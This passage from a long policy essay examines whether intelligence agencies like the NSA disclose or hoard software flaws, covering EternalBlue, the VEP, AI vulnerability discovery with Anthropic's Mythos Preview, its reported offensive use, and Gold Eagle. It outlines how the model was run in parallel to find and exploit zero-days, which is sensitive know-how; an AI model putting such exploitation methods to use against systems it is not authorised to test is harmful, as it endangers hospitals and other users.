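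The CIA, which has no comparable duty to protect other people's computers, provides some further evidence that a defensive arm makes a difference. It had known for more than a year how to exploit flaws in Cisco switches and learned in late 2016 that information about its hacking tools had leaked. According to Cisco, the CIA did not warn the company, whose engineers learned from WikiLeaks the following March that more than 300 products were at risk. In the same months the NSA told Microsoft about EternalBlue before the Shadow Brokers published it. But the evidence is modest, because the companies whose firewalls appeared in the Shadow Brokers' first release had received no warning either.

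Levy also assumes that a separate agency would have no right to take part. In the United States, Homeland Security is outside the NSA but has a seat on the review board, and can vote against the spies on any flaw that reaches the board. A law could give the BSI or ANSSI a similar right. Enforcing it would be harder, because the spies would still have to report the flaws they found, and the early years of the VEP show that they may not.

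### Arguments for separating them

The main argument for separating the two missions is that a combined agency has a conflict of interest and its leaders usually come from the spying side. Officers who have spent months on an exploit will argue hard to keep it, and the person who decides also answers for how much intelligence the agency collects. A defender in a separate agency can appeal to a different minister without damaging their career.

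Encryption standards make the conflict worse. After the 2016 merger, Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* asked how an organization could help build strong standards while belonging to one that spends huge sums on breaking them. Standards experts already had reason to worry because the NSA had promoted Dual_EC_DRBG, a suspect random number generator. But the agency's defensive directorate was still formally separate at the time, so separating the missions within one agency had not prevented the problem.

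People also have to trust a defensive agency before they will report their flaws and break-ins to it. The French government makes this argument for ANSSI, and the Review Group made it for the United States. The argument is plausible, but the NCSC has built close relations with industry while belonging to GCHQ. Its public staff and its promise not to put outsiders' reports through the Equities Process may matter more to companies than who employs its director.

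Governments still disagree about whether cyber defense belongs inside an intelligence agency. In November 2024 Sweden put its national cybersecurity center under its signals intelligence agency, while Denmark was preparing to move most of its own center out of military intelligence.

### What the comparison cannot show

None of the five countries publishes the figures needed to tell whether those with separate agencies disclose a larger share of the flaws they find. Even the British and American counts leave out the flaws that the agencies kept. Companies sometimes credit an agency publicly, as Microsoft credited the NSA for CurveBall, but these credits are a poor substitute for those figures because they miss flaws reported anonymously or through an intermediary.

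The countries also differ in many ways besides where they put their defenders. The NSA probably finds many more flaws than the BND or the DGSE, and it has far more customers asking for intelligence. A small service may keep few flaws secret because it has found few. China's arrangement depends on its reporting rule and on the ruling party's authority over companies and courts. With five countries and this many differences, nobody can attribute a difference in disclosure to structure alone.

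Comparing one agency with itself over time avoids some of these problems. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret while its defenders had their own directorate, and disclosed CurveBall after it had merged the directorates and then given defense a leader again. If a separate directorate were the main safeguard, the opposite should have happened. But the two flaws were very different, and between the two decisions the White House had begun a stronger review and the theft of the NSA's tools had embarrassed the agency.

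Governments could make a better comparison possible, without naming any flaws, by publishing each year how many flaws their agencies found or bought, how many they disclosed, and how long they held the disclosed ones before telling the maker. IPCO already sees the British decisions and could check these totals before GCHQ released them. Congress already requires some of these figures from ODNI. Germany and France would first need a rule requiring their intelligence services to report the flaws they find to another body.

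## AI that finds vulnerabilities, and the NSA's use of it

A duty to report flaws matters more when an agency can find thousands of them. Until recently, finding a serious flaw in well-tested software took a lot of expert labor, which limited how many an agency could hold. That limit weakened sharply on April 7, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that this general-purpose model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

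The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible mistakes, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the attack. Many copies worked at the same time, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy filtered out the trivial findings.

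The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let anyone crash a machine over the network. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits. The researchers gave both models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. Still, the Firefox flaws already had patches, and not every flaw the model found led to a usable attack. Carlini and colleagues thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg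 would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organizations access through its Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 organizations had access in April. In June Anthropic added roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

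### Thousands of flaws, few patches

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

Anthropic has published more about its own scan of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of its public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

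| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched.

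People also have to check the model's findings. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 94 percent as real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so some may be false alarms.

The severity ratings are less reliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, also found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard listed 421. These problems matter for judging the model's value to an intelligence agency, which has little use for minor flaws, however many it has.

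Bruce Schneier was more dismissive in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check. The Firefox exploits are strong evidence that Mythos was better than Anthropic's earlier model at turning flaws into attacks. But if Schneier is right about finding flaws, secret ones are less likely to stay secret, because many more people could already find them.

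Microsoft's experience supports the claim that AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find. ProPublica reported that in mid-May the company was racing to fix the weaknesses Mythos was uncovering in its code. Microsoft's monthly update covered a record 206 vulnerabilities in June and 622 in July, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

So far, attackers do not seem to favor the flaws that AI finds. CyberScoop describes a VulnCheck study of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with AI's help in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the same share as all vulnerabilities published in that period. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent. The main tools were also new, since Glasswing started in April and Microsoft and OpenAI introduced theirs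 in May.

The study could count only published flaws that were credited to AI, so it would miss any that a spy found with AI and kept secret. VulnCheck did find that attackers were exploiting published flaws sooner, after an average of 80 days, compared with 120 in 2025. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Both findings can be true if attackers treat AI-found flaws like any others but now exploit all flaws faster.

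### What the NSA reportedly does with Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, on April 19, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. It cited two sources, one of whom said the model's use was spreading within the Defense Department. Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with the model, but said other organizations mostly used it to scan their own systems. Some later articles, including *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026), reported that the NSA was scanning its own systems too, which Axios had not said.

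Senator Mark Warner provided better evidence of defensive use. He told a congressional hearing that, according to the NSA's chief, General Rudd, the model had broken into nearly all US classified systems within hours. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which cites the Associated Press's report of the remark, describes this as a controlled exercise involving Anthropic and the agency. An unnamed official told the AP that the model had found flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them. Even by the official's account, the exercise exposed weaknesses in systems that the NSA has a formal duty to protect.

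By the start of May, Bleiberg had reported in the Bloomberg story *Sources* that the NSA was also testing Mythos on Microsoft products and widely used programs from other companies. The agency compared the model with its existing tools and was impressed by its speed, according to Curry. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say what the model had found or whether the NSA already knew about it.

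Outsiders cannot easily judge the purpose of these tests, because a search for flaws in Windows looks the same whether the agency means to warn Microsoft or to write an exploit. The VEP would require the NSA to submit any new flaw for review, but officials do not appear to have said whether it submitted any.

In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help staff use the model and adapt it to specialized tasks. The Financial Times's sources expected the model to help the agency get into networks in countries such as China and Iran, but they did not know whether the engineers were assisting with live operations. The reported argument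 for the program was that America's adversaries would certainly use such models, so the United States needed an early lead.

WinBuzzer reported that neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement. When Axios asked about the NSA's access in April, Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. The evidence for offensive use comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper's report, which other outlets repeated. Such use is plausible because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job and the model is good at it, but the public does not know whether the work has gone beyond preparation.

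This happened during a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" under a $200 million contract, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, the government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which was meant to keep its products out of the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and by June two courts had issued contradictory rulings.

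Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covers hacking foreign governments, so the reported work would not violate the terms that caused the dispute. But it fits poorly with Glasswing, which Anthropic presented as a way to help defenders. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the agency's use moved from its own systems to Microsoft's and then to offense, although its account of the first step relies on the misreading of Axios. The three uses may also have overlapped from the start.

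The government continued to treat Anthropic inconsistently. In June the administration forced the company to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. By mid-July officials were planning to use Mythos in a federal program to find and fix flaws, and by December Anthropic had reported its cryptographic discoveries to the government. Since June, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the offensive work, or announced that it has ended.

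### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, days before the Financial Times report, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on AI and security. Two of its provisions affect the choice between offense and defense. One creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the other gives the government early access to powerful models.

The order required the treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA's director and the head of CISA. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning to avoid duplicate work, confirms that reported flaws are real, and decides which to patch first. The order also directed Homeland Security to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including powerful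 AI models where appropriate.

The provision on early access gives the NSA more power. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order expressly rules out using this section to require licenses for new models.

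If the NSA shares in the government's access, it could search foreign and American products for 30 days before most defenders had the same model. That is a long time, because such a model can search an operating system overnight. The order makes access subject to "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements, so a developer could ask the government to promise not to use its model for attacks during those 30 days, but the order doesn't require such a promise.

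### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

The administration launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. The White House's announcement (2026) lists the same departments but does not mention the NSA.

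Suppose a company's AI finds a flaw in the operating system that hospitals use. The company submits it through an intake platform that the government built with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The clearinghouse confirms that the flaw is real and that nobody is already working on it. Engineers from industry and government then judge how urgent it is and work on a fix. A coordination hub shares the details with those who need them, although in July administrators were still building a way to share them without leaks.

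Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists some of the important details still missing from the published plans. The government had not said which companies take part, how the program chooses software to test, or how long it keeps findings before sharing them with everyone else. It was also unclear whether the program shares every flaw in the same way. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

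Neither the order nor the announcement bars the NSA from using a submitted flaw for espionage. An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which officials say makes Gold Eagle possible, partly limits such use. It lets federal agencies use what companies share under it only for listed purposes. Most of these are protective, such as defending a computer system or identifying a vulnerability, but agencies may also use the information to prevent a terrorist act or serious economic harm.

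This limit has some value because the list of permitted uses does not include ordinary spying on a foreign ministry. But it applies only to information that companies share under that law, and outsiders cannot check whether agencies obey the limit. The law was due to expire in September 2026, and an official told The Record in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal.

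The order also does not require the NSA to submit the flaws it finds. The agency's only known duty is still to take them through the VEP, which has exemptions. Companies may therefore send their discoveries to a program the NSA advises on, while the NSA shares only what it chooses to. China's reporting rule raises a similar concern about spies reading reports meant for defenders, although reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary.

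On July 15, a day after the launch, the NSA joined CISA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan in publishing guidance on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, according to Inside Privacy. The guidance is useful for defense, but it does not determine what the NSA does with vulnerabilities it finds itself.

Gold Eagle could also improve the agency's decisions. If NSA staff can compare the clearinghouse's reports with the agency's own stock of vulnerabilities, they will learn at once that others have found some of the same ones, and can measure how often this happens. No public document says whether they may do this. With the same access, the agency's hackers would learn which of their exploits were about to stop working, and so which to use while they still could.

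### More rediscovery

AI makes it more likely that different people will find the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of the model a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Two organizations that use the same model to search the same program will often find the same flaws, as people with similar fuzzers do. An intelligence service and a software company using similar models would also find some of the same flaws.

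Garrity found some direct evidence of this. Eighteen of the findings Anthropic had made public already had patches before the company reported them. That is about 9 percent of the 202 findings then marked as fixed, after less than five months. This share is a poor estimate of a yearly rate, because the outcome of most findings was still unknown and a programmer can remove a flaw by accident while changing code. Garrity expected such collisions to become more common as unreported findings age.

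AI may most affect the oldest flaws that an agency holds. RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year suggested that others were unlikely to find such a flaw in any given year, but Mythos found flaws that people had missed for 16 and 27 years. An agency can no longer count on a flaw staying secret just because people have missed it for a decade, if it is the kind that a model can find in a night.

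The flaws the NSA has found most recently will not stay NOBUS ("nobody but us") for long, even if only the United States now has the model that found them. Semafor reported in June that the best open-source models were less than a year behind the leading ones. Anyone can download and run open-source models, including foreign intelligence services. Many others may therefore be able to find the same flaws by next year.

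Under the rule V > (r + l) × H, if the harm is $500 million and the risk of a leak or capture is 2 percent, raising the rediscovery rate from 15 percent to a hypothetical 50 percent increases the yearly cost of keeping a flaw from $85 million to $260 million.

Leaks could also become more dangerous. Anthropic, its partners and Gold Eagle all hold details of unpatched flaws, and anyone who copied one of those collections would get thousands of leads at once. Anthropic's public ledger reduces the risk by listing a coded fingerprint for each unpatched flaw instead of a description. Curry reported in May that at least one unauthorized group had gained access to Mythos itself.

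### Cheaper exploits and faster patches

An agency that can replace an exploit cheaply loses less when it discloses a flaw. Healey's estimates assumed prices from $100,000 to $1 million for a purchased flaw, whereas the whole OpenBSD search cost under $20,000. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the search found a way to crash a machine, not a finished tool for spying on it. Even so, V clearly falls when another way in takes only a few nights of computing, because V counts only what the agency could not learn by other means.

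Adversaries benefit in the same way. If a foreign service can replace its exploits overnight, disclosing one flaw does less to limit the harm it can do, so H falls too. Easy replacement is therefore a stronger argument for disclosing a rare, dangerous flaw than one of hundreds like it. It might also lead an agency to keep a larger stock and use each exploit quickly, before someone else finds the flaw, as Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts.

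Faster patching shortens the life of an exploit, but so far it has helped some users much more than others. Companies that fix their own code can patch quickly. Customers used Anthropic's publicly released Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while volunteer maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) predicts that AI will favor defenders in new software but offers less hope for old devices that have no security team or cannot be patched.

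Rob Joyce, the former White House cyber adviser, had made a similar point in September 2025, warning that finding flaws was only part of the problem and that poorly maintained software would become the biggest risk (TechCentral.ie, *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse*, 2025). If only the manufacturer can update a hospital scanner, disclosing a flaw in the scanner protects nobody until the manufacturer fixes it.

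Disclosure has also become riskier for people who update slowly. Schneier wrote in September that AI models are good at working out an exploit from a patch, so attackers can use a flaw as soon as the update appears (Schneier on Security (2026)). This risk is a good reason for an agency to keep a flaw secret only if the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is less likely as rediscovery increases. It is a better reason to help hospitals install patches on the first day.

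### Could the supply run out?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer and professor, argued that AI could reduce the supply of exploits that governments depend on. Police and intelligence agencies often use hacking tools because encryption stops them from reading a suspect's messages in transit. The companies that sell these tools need undiscovered flaws to build them. If software makers continuously search their own code and patch what they find, there may be fewer flaws left to sell, according to *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

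Software makers have an advantage over attackers in finding flaws. Microsoft can run a model on the source code of Windows before it releases a new version, while a foreign service usually has only the finished program, which is harder to search. Schneier expects the number of reported flaws to keep rising as models improve and then to fall as fewer flaws remain, though he does not claim to know when.

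There is little sign of that fall yet. The number of possible flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software rose by 65 percent between May and November. Programmers also keep writing new code, often with AI, and making new mistakes in it. Green's argument is more convincing for a few products, such as phones and browsers, whose makers have the money to search constantly for flaws, than for software in general.

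A shortage of vulnerabilities could also make agencies less willing to disclose them. If the NSA had 50 ways into a phone, it would lose little by telling the maker about one, but if it had only two, each would be far more valuable and officials would fight harder to keep both. The public would still be safer overall because the other 48 flaws would be gone.

The supply of flaws will probably shrink more slowly in products that Americans do not use. American AI companies have mainly scanned open-source programs and their partners' software, and have less reason to search equipment that only Russian or Chinese organizations run. The NSA could keep flaws in that equipment secret without endangering American hospitals. If AI removes many flaws from shared products but fewer from foreign ones, the agency's two missions will conflict less often. But Chinese companies can scan their own products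 too, so this advantage might not last.

### A review process built for a hundred flaws

In an article published on September 21, Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it decides which vulnerabilities to keep for offensive operations, because AI will find many more of them. They also recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers.

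The White House reportedly reviewed about 100 flaws in one year around 2015. In the year to November 2026, outside firms confirmed 6,009 flaws found by Anthropic's models. If the NSA found that many and submitted them all, the secretariat would have to handle about 24 every working day. If other departments contested one in ten, the board would face about 50 disputes at each monthly meeting, too many to study each one as carefully as the charter expects.

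The officials would probably have to sort flaws by type. For example, they could disclose every flaw that AI finds in widely used American products unless an agency asks for an exception, and have the board examine only those requests. Intelligence officers would object that this rule might give away an excellent exploit by default. But the agency would know which flaws it wanted, and it would have to show why each one was worth the risk.

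The order on AI allows nondisclosure agreements to cover the government's early access to new models, presumably to protect the developer's secrets. Neither the order nor the VEP charter makes clear whether, under the exemption for such agreements, a flaw that the NSA found with one of these models could escape review. A single sentence in the charter could clarify this.

Reporting thousands of flaws would create a different problem, because many maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the summary of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. She sees growing tension between offensive and defensive interests, and argues that governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams must coordinate disclosure. For the NSA, that could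 mean sending a proposed patch with each report and starting with the flaws that threaten the most people.

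## What decides whether an agency discloses

However the government sorts the flaws that AI finds, somebody has to decide which ones to keep. The table compares eight such decisions.

| Case | Who found the weakness | Who decided | Who could check the decision | Choice | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1970s | IBM and probably the NSA | IBM, advised by the NSA | A Senate committee, afterward | Strengthened the tables, shortened the key, kept the attack secret | Academics rediscovered the attack |
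| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | The NSA, which designed it | The NSA, then NIST | NIST | Left a possible back door in the standard | Outside researchers, then Snowden's documents |
| Firewall flaws | NSA | Apparently the NSA alone | The White House from 2014, but no sign that it did | Retained | Shadow Brokers leak |
| EternalBlue | NSA | Apparently the NSA alone | The White House from 2014, but no sign that it did | Retained, then disclosed after the theft | Shadow Brokers leak |
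| Cisco switches | CIA | Apparently the CIA alone | The review board, if the CIA told it | Retained | WikiLeaks |
| BlueKeep, 2019 | GCHQ's NCSC, as far as is known | GCHQ | IPCO's inspectors | Disclosed | Microsoft credited the NCSC |
| CurveBall, 2020 | NSA | Presumably the review board | Other departments and the White House | Disclosed | Microsoft and the NSA announced it |
| Cryptographic findings, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies, in consultation with the government | No known outside body | Told the government, withheld details from the public | Official notices, then the companies' statement |

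Agencies kept the firewall flaws, EternalBlue and the Cisco switch flaws secret without any known review by outsiders. They disclosed BlueKeep and CurveBall under procedures that let others see the decision. This fits the reformers' belief that outside checks lead to disclosure, but two disclosures are little evidence, and both came after the Shadow Brokers had embarrassed the NSA. That embarrassment alone may have made the agencies more cautious.

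### Does an agency with both missions favor offense?

Under the rule V > (r + l) × H, an agency should keep a flaw if the intelligence is worth more than the expected harm from leaks and rediscovery, so keeping a flaw is not in itself a sign of bias. An agency favors offense if it keeps flaws that fail this test, because it gives too little weight to harm to other people.

The flaws that the Shadow Brokers exposed are the most direct evidence of such a bias. Besides EternalBlue, the NSA had withheld flaws in firewalls that protect American companies, more than two years after President Obama made disclosure the default. Healey thought the agency had probably not broken the letter of Obama's policy but had "almost certainly violated the president's intent". The best defense he could suggest was that the NSA might have been watching for signs that anyone else knew of the flaws, and ready to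 warn the makers if so. Even if it had such a plan, it did not warn the makers before the thieves went public.

Dual_EC_DRBG is stronger evidence if the NSA holds the master key, as most of the circumstantial evidence suggests. In the other cases the agency found a weakness and stayed silent, whereas here it would have created one while advising on a standard meant to protect Americans. The agency may have expected the weakness not to harm Americans, but the Juniper break-in showed that this was too optimistic.

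The spending gap is weaker evidence, because the reported 90 percent for offense includes a lot of ordinary eavesdropping. Also, Congress and the president set the budget, so the gap may reflect their priorities more than the agency's.

The NSA's reported disclosure rate of 91 percent, its disclosure of CurveBall, and its help in hardening DES are evidence for the other side. The DES case supports both views, because the agency also pressed for a shorter key. CurveBall shows that the NSA will disclose a serious flaw in Windows, though this flaw was less useful than EternalBlue.

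### How a high disclosure rate can hide a bias

The disclosure rate counts every flaw equally, so it can be high even if the agency keeps most of the flaws that matter. Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 flaws, of which 50 would let an attacker spread through networks as EternalBlue did. It keeps 40 of those 50 and another 50 of the 950 ordinary flaws. It discloses the other 910, or 91 percent, while keeping 80 percent of the most dangerous ones.

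If each dangerous flaw could do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 1,000 flaws could do 50,950 units of harm in all. The 910 disclosures remove 10,900 of those units, or about 21 percent. All these numbers are invented except the published disclosure rate of 91 percent, which would also be consistent with the NSA keeping mostly harmless flaws.

An agency has a reason to keep dangerous flaws secret, because the qualities that make a flaw useful to a spy also make it harmful in other hands. A flaw that works on every Windows machine without the user clicking anything gives the agency access to more targets, but it also exposes more hospitals to attack if someone else finds it. A flaw's value to the agency (V) and its potential harm (H) therefore tend to rise together, and a board that slightly underweights H will make its worst mistakes on the most dangerous flaws.

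A small stock of zero-days doesn't guarantee safety either. In 2016, Healey estimated that the NSA had only "several dozen" usable zero-days. The flaw behind EternalBlue was still unpatched at the time, and that one flaw was enough to let WannaCry spread.

The rate also does not cover other agencies, or flaws that the NSA did not find itself. Healey said in a talk that year that the NSA prefers to find flaws itself, while the CIA prefers to buy them. An agency that pays for a flaw has more reason to keep it secret, so the CIA's disclosure rate may well be lower.

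### Why leaks and announcements both mislead

The public learned about all the retained software flaws in the table from leaks, and about both disclosed ones from announcements. A thief who copies an agency's tools gets only flaws that the agency kept, so the stolen collection would look the same whether the agency had disclosed 10 percent of its flaws or 99 percent. When an agency announces a disclosure, it chooses one that reflects well on it.

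CurveBall is therefore only weak evidence about whether the NSA favors offense. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that the NSA favors offense and that it weighs both missions fairly. A fair agency would almost certainly announce at least one serious disclosure over several years, say with 99 percent probability. An agency that favors offense would probably do so too, since it can spare some flaws and gains goodwill by disclosing them. If its probability is 90 percent, the announcement lowers the chance that the NSA favors offense from 50 percent to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 percent.

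The existence of EternalBlue is equally weak evidence of a bias toward attack, because a fair agency would also keep some flaws secret. The details of a leak can be more informative. The Shadow Brokers' files showed which products the NSA was willing to leave exposed and roughly how old its exploits were. But these details may not be typical, because thieves take what they can reach and publish what will attract attention.

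Leaks also make the harm from retained flaws much easier to see than the benefit. After EternalBlue became public, the Russian hacking group APT28 used it in hotel networks, where the group stole usernames and passwords, according to ASIS International. No comparable account exists of what the NSA learned with the exploit in five years. Leaks have shifted the debate. Marshall Erwin, a former intelligence analyst then at Mozilla, told The Cipher Brief that people had previously concentrated on the chance that others would discover the same flaw independently. In 2015, according to the same article, a hacker stole details of at least three zero-days from Hacking Team, a company that sold surveillance software to governments.

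Inspectors who can examine any decision avoid most of these problems. A Belfer Center paper on the American process recommended clear oversight because it would raise public confidence, but oversight would also produce better evidence. Britain's inspectors had doubts about the combined risk of the flaws GCHQ keeps, but they were satisfied with its individual decisions, which is evidence against a crude bias toward offense in an agency with both missions.

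### Why the easier goal to measure tends to win

Economists have a general explanation for why an organization with two jobs may neglect one without anyone intending it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks for an employer who can measure some results better than others. Its example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on tested skills and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

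In the model, the employer observes each result with some error and ties pay to what it observes. Employees dislike having their pay depend on luck, so a large error makes it expensive to reward a task strongly. In the simplest case, with one task and suitable units, the best reward for each unit of measured output is

reward = b ÷ (1 + c × n)

where b is the value of the work to the employer, c is the employee's dislike of risk, and n is the size of the measurement error (its variance). Let b and c both equal 1. If n is 0.25 for gathering intelligence, the best reward is 0.8. If n is 9 for preventing attacks, it is 0.1, although both tasks are equally valuable. An employee who must choose between them for the next hour will gather intelligence.

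The benefits of intelligence are easier to see than the benefits of disclosure. If the NSA uses a software flaw to collect a foreign ministry's messages, the official who receives them can say whether they were useful and ask for more. If it instead reports the flaw and nobody attacks the hospitals that use the software, no one can tell whether the report prevented anything. If an adversary had a 15 percent chance of finding each flaw within a year, an agency that disclosed 20 flaws would prevent about three discoveries in the first year, but it couldn't tell which three, and the hospitals wouldn't know they had been in danger.

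An agency can easily count its disclosures, but rewarding that count would create the same problem as rewarding test scores. Staff could raise the total by reporting many minor flaws while keeping the valuable ones, so an agency with a disclosure rate of 91 percent could still be biased toward attack.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can weaken the rewards for the measurable task, and may do best to pay a fixed wage. It can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, which supports giving the NSA's defenders their own staff and chief. But even with separate jobs, somebody must still choose what to do with each flaw. The model also fits the NSA only loosely, since its officers already earn salaries, so any incentive to favor intelligence has to come from promotions, prestige and budgets.

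### Missions and secondary goals

In *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that government agencies cannot keep the money they save, cannot freely hire or buy, and must serve goals that others set for them. Their managers therefore pay close attention to outsiders who can make trouble. In his example, the head of a motor vehicle registry gains little by shortening the lines and mainly needs to keep complaints to the legislature down. Officials will complain to the NSA if its reports on a foreign ministry stop arriving, but hospitals can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of.

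Wilson also thought that agencies develop a strong sense of mission and resist work that does not fit it. In a review of the book, the blogger davekasten gives the example of workplace inspectors who wrote up simple safety violations and neglected health hazards that did more harm but were harder to measure. Staff at the Social Security Administration were happy to send out pension checks, but their morale collapsed when they also had to judge who was disabled.

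The NSA only partly fits this account. It has long protected military communications, and has specialists and traditions devoted to that work. But protecting hospitals is outside its formal mission, so even staff who care about defense may see it as another department's job.

Biber (2009) combines the two lines of thought in the law review article *Too Many Things to Do*. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if it interferes with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency wants exactly what Congress wants. So the NSA could have kept the EternalBlue exploit even if the employees who worried about it were sincere about defense.

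Biber's condition that the goals must conflict helps explain the NSA's choices on DES. The agency could still try every key if the cipher's tables were stronger, so strengthening them hardly hindered its codebreakers. A longer key would have made that search harder, and the agency pressed for a shorter one. Biber's argument also implies that defense should have suffered more once rival countries began using the same software.

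His main example is the US Forest Service, whose original tasks were protecting watersheds and producing timber. Congress added wildlife and recreation to its explicit goals in 1960 and strengthened environmental protections in 1976. But the Service kept increasing timber production through the 1980s, and in a 1990 survey its employees said it concentrated heavily on timber. It was also slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depended on the old forests the Service was cutting.

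American intelligence agencies have a similar gap in their records, since ODNI could not say how many of the flaws they disclosed in fiscal 2023 had patches. Makers usually announce their patches, so the agencies could find out with little effort. An agency that cared as much about defense as about intelligence would probably have checked.

Biber also points out that public agencies, which often pay less than companies, use their mission to attract staff. This may favor offense at the NSA, because a talented hacker can earn more defending networks at a private company but can't legally break into a foreign ministry there.

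One proposed remedy is to let another agency speak for the neglected goal or block decisions that harm it. An agency that can only comment adds little burden but is easy to ignore, while one with a veto is more effective but causes more delay. Homeland Security falls between the two because it has a vote on the review board but can be outvoted.

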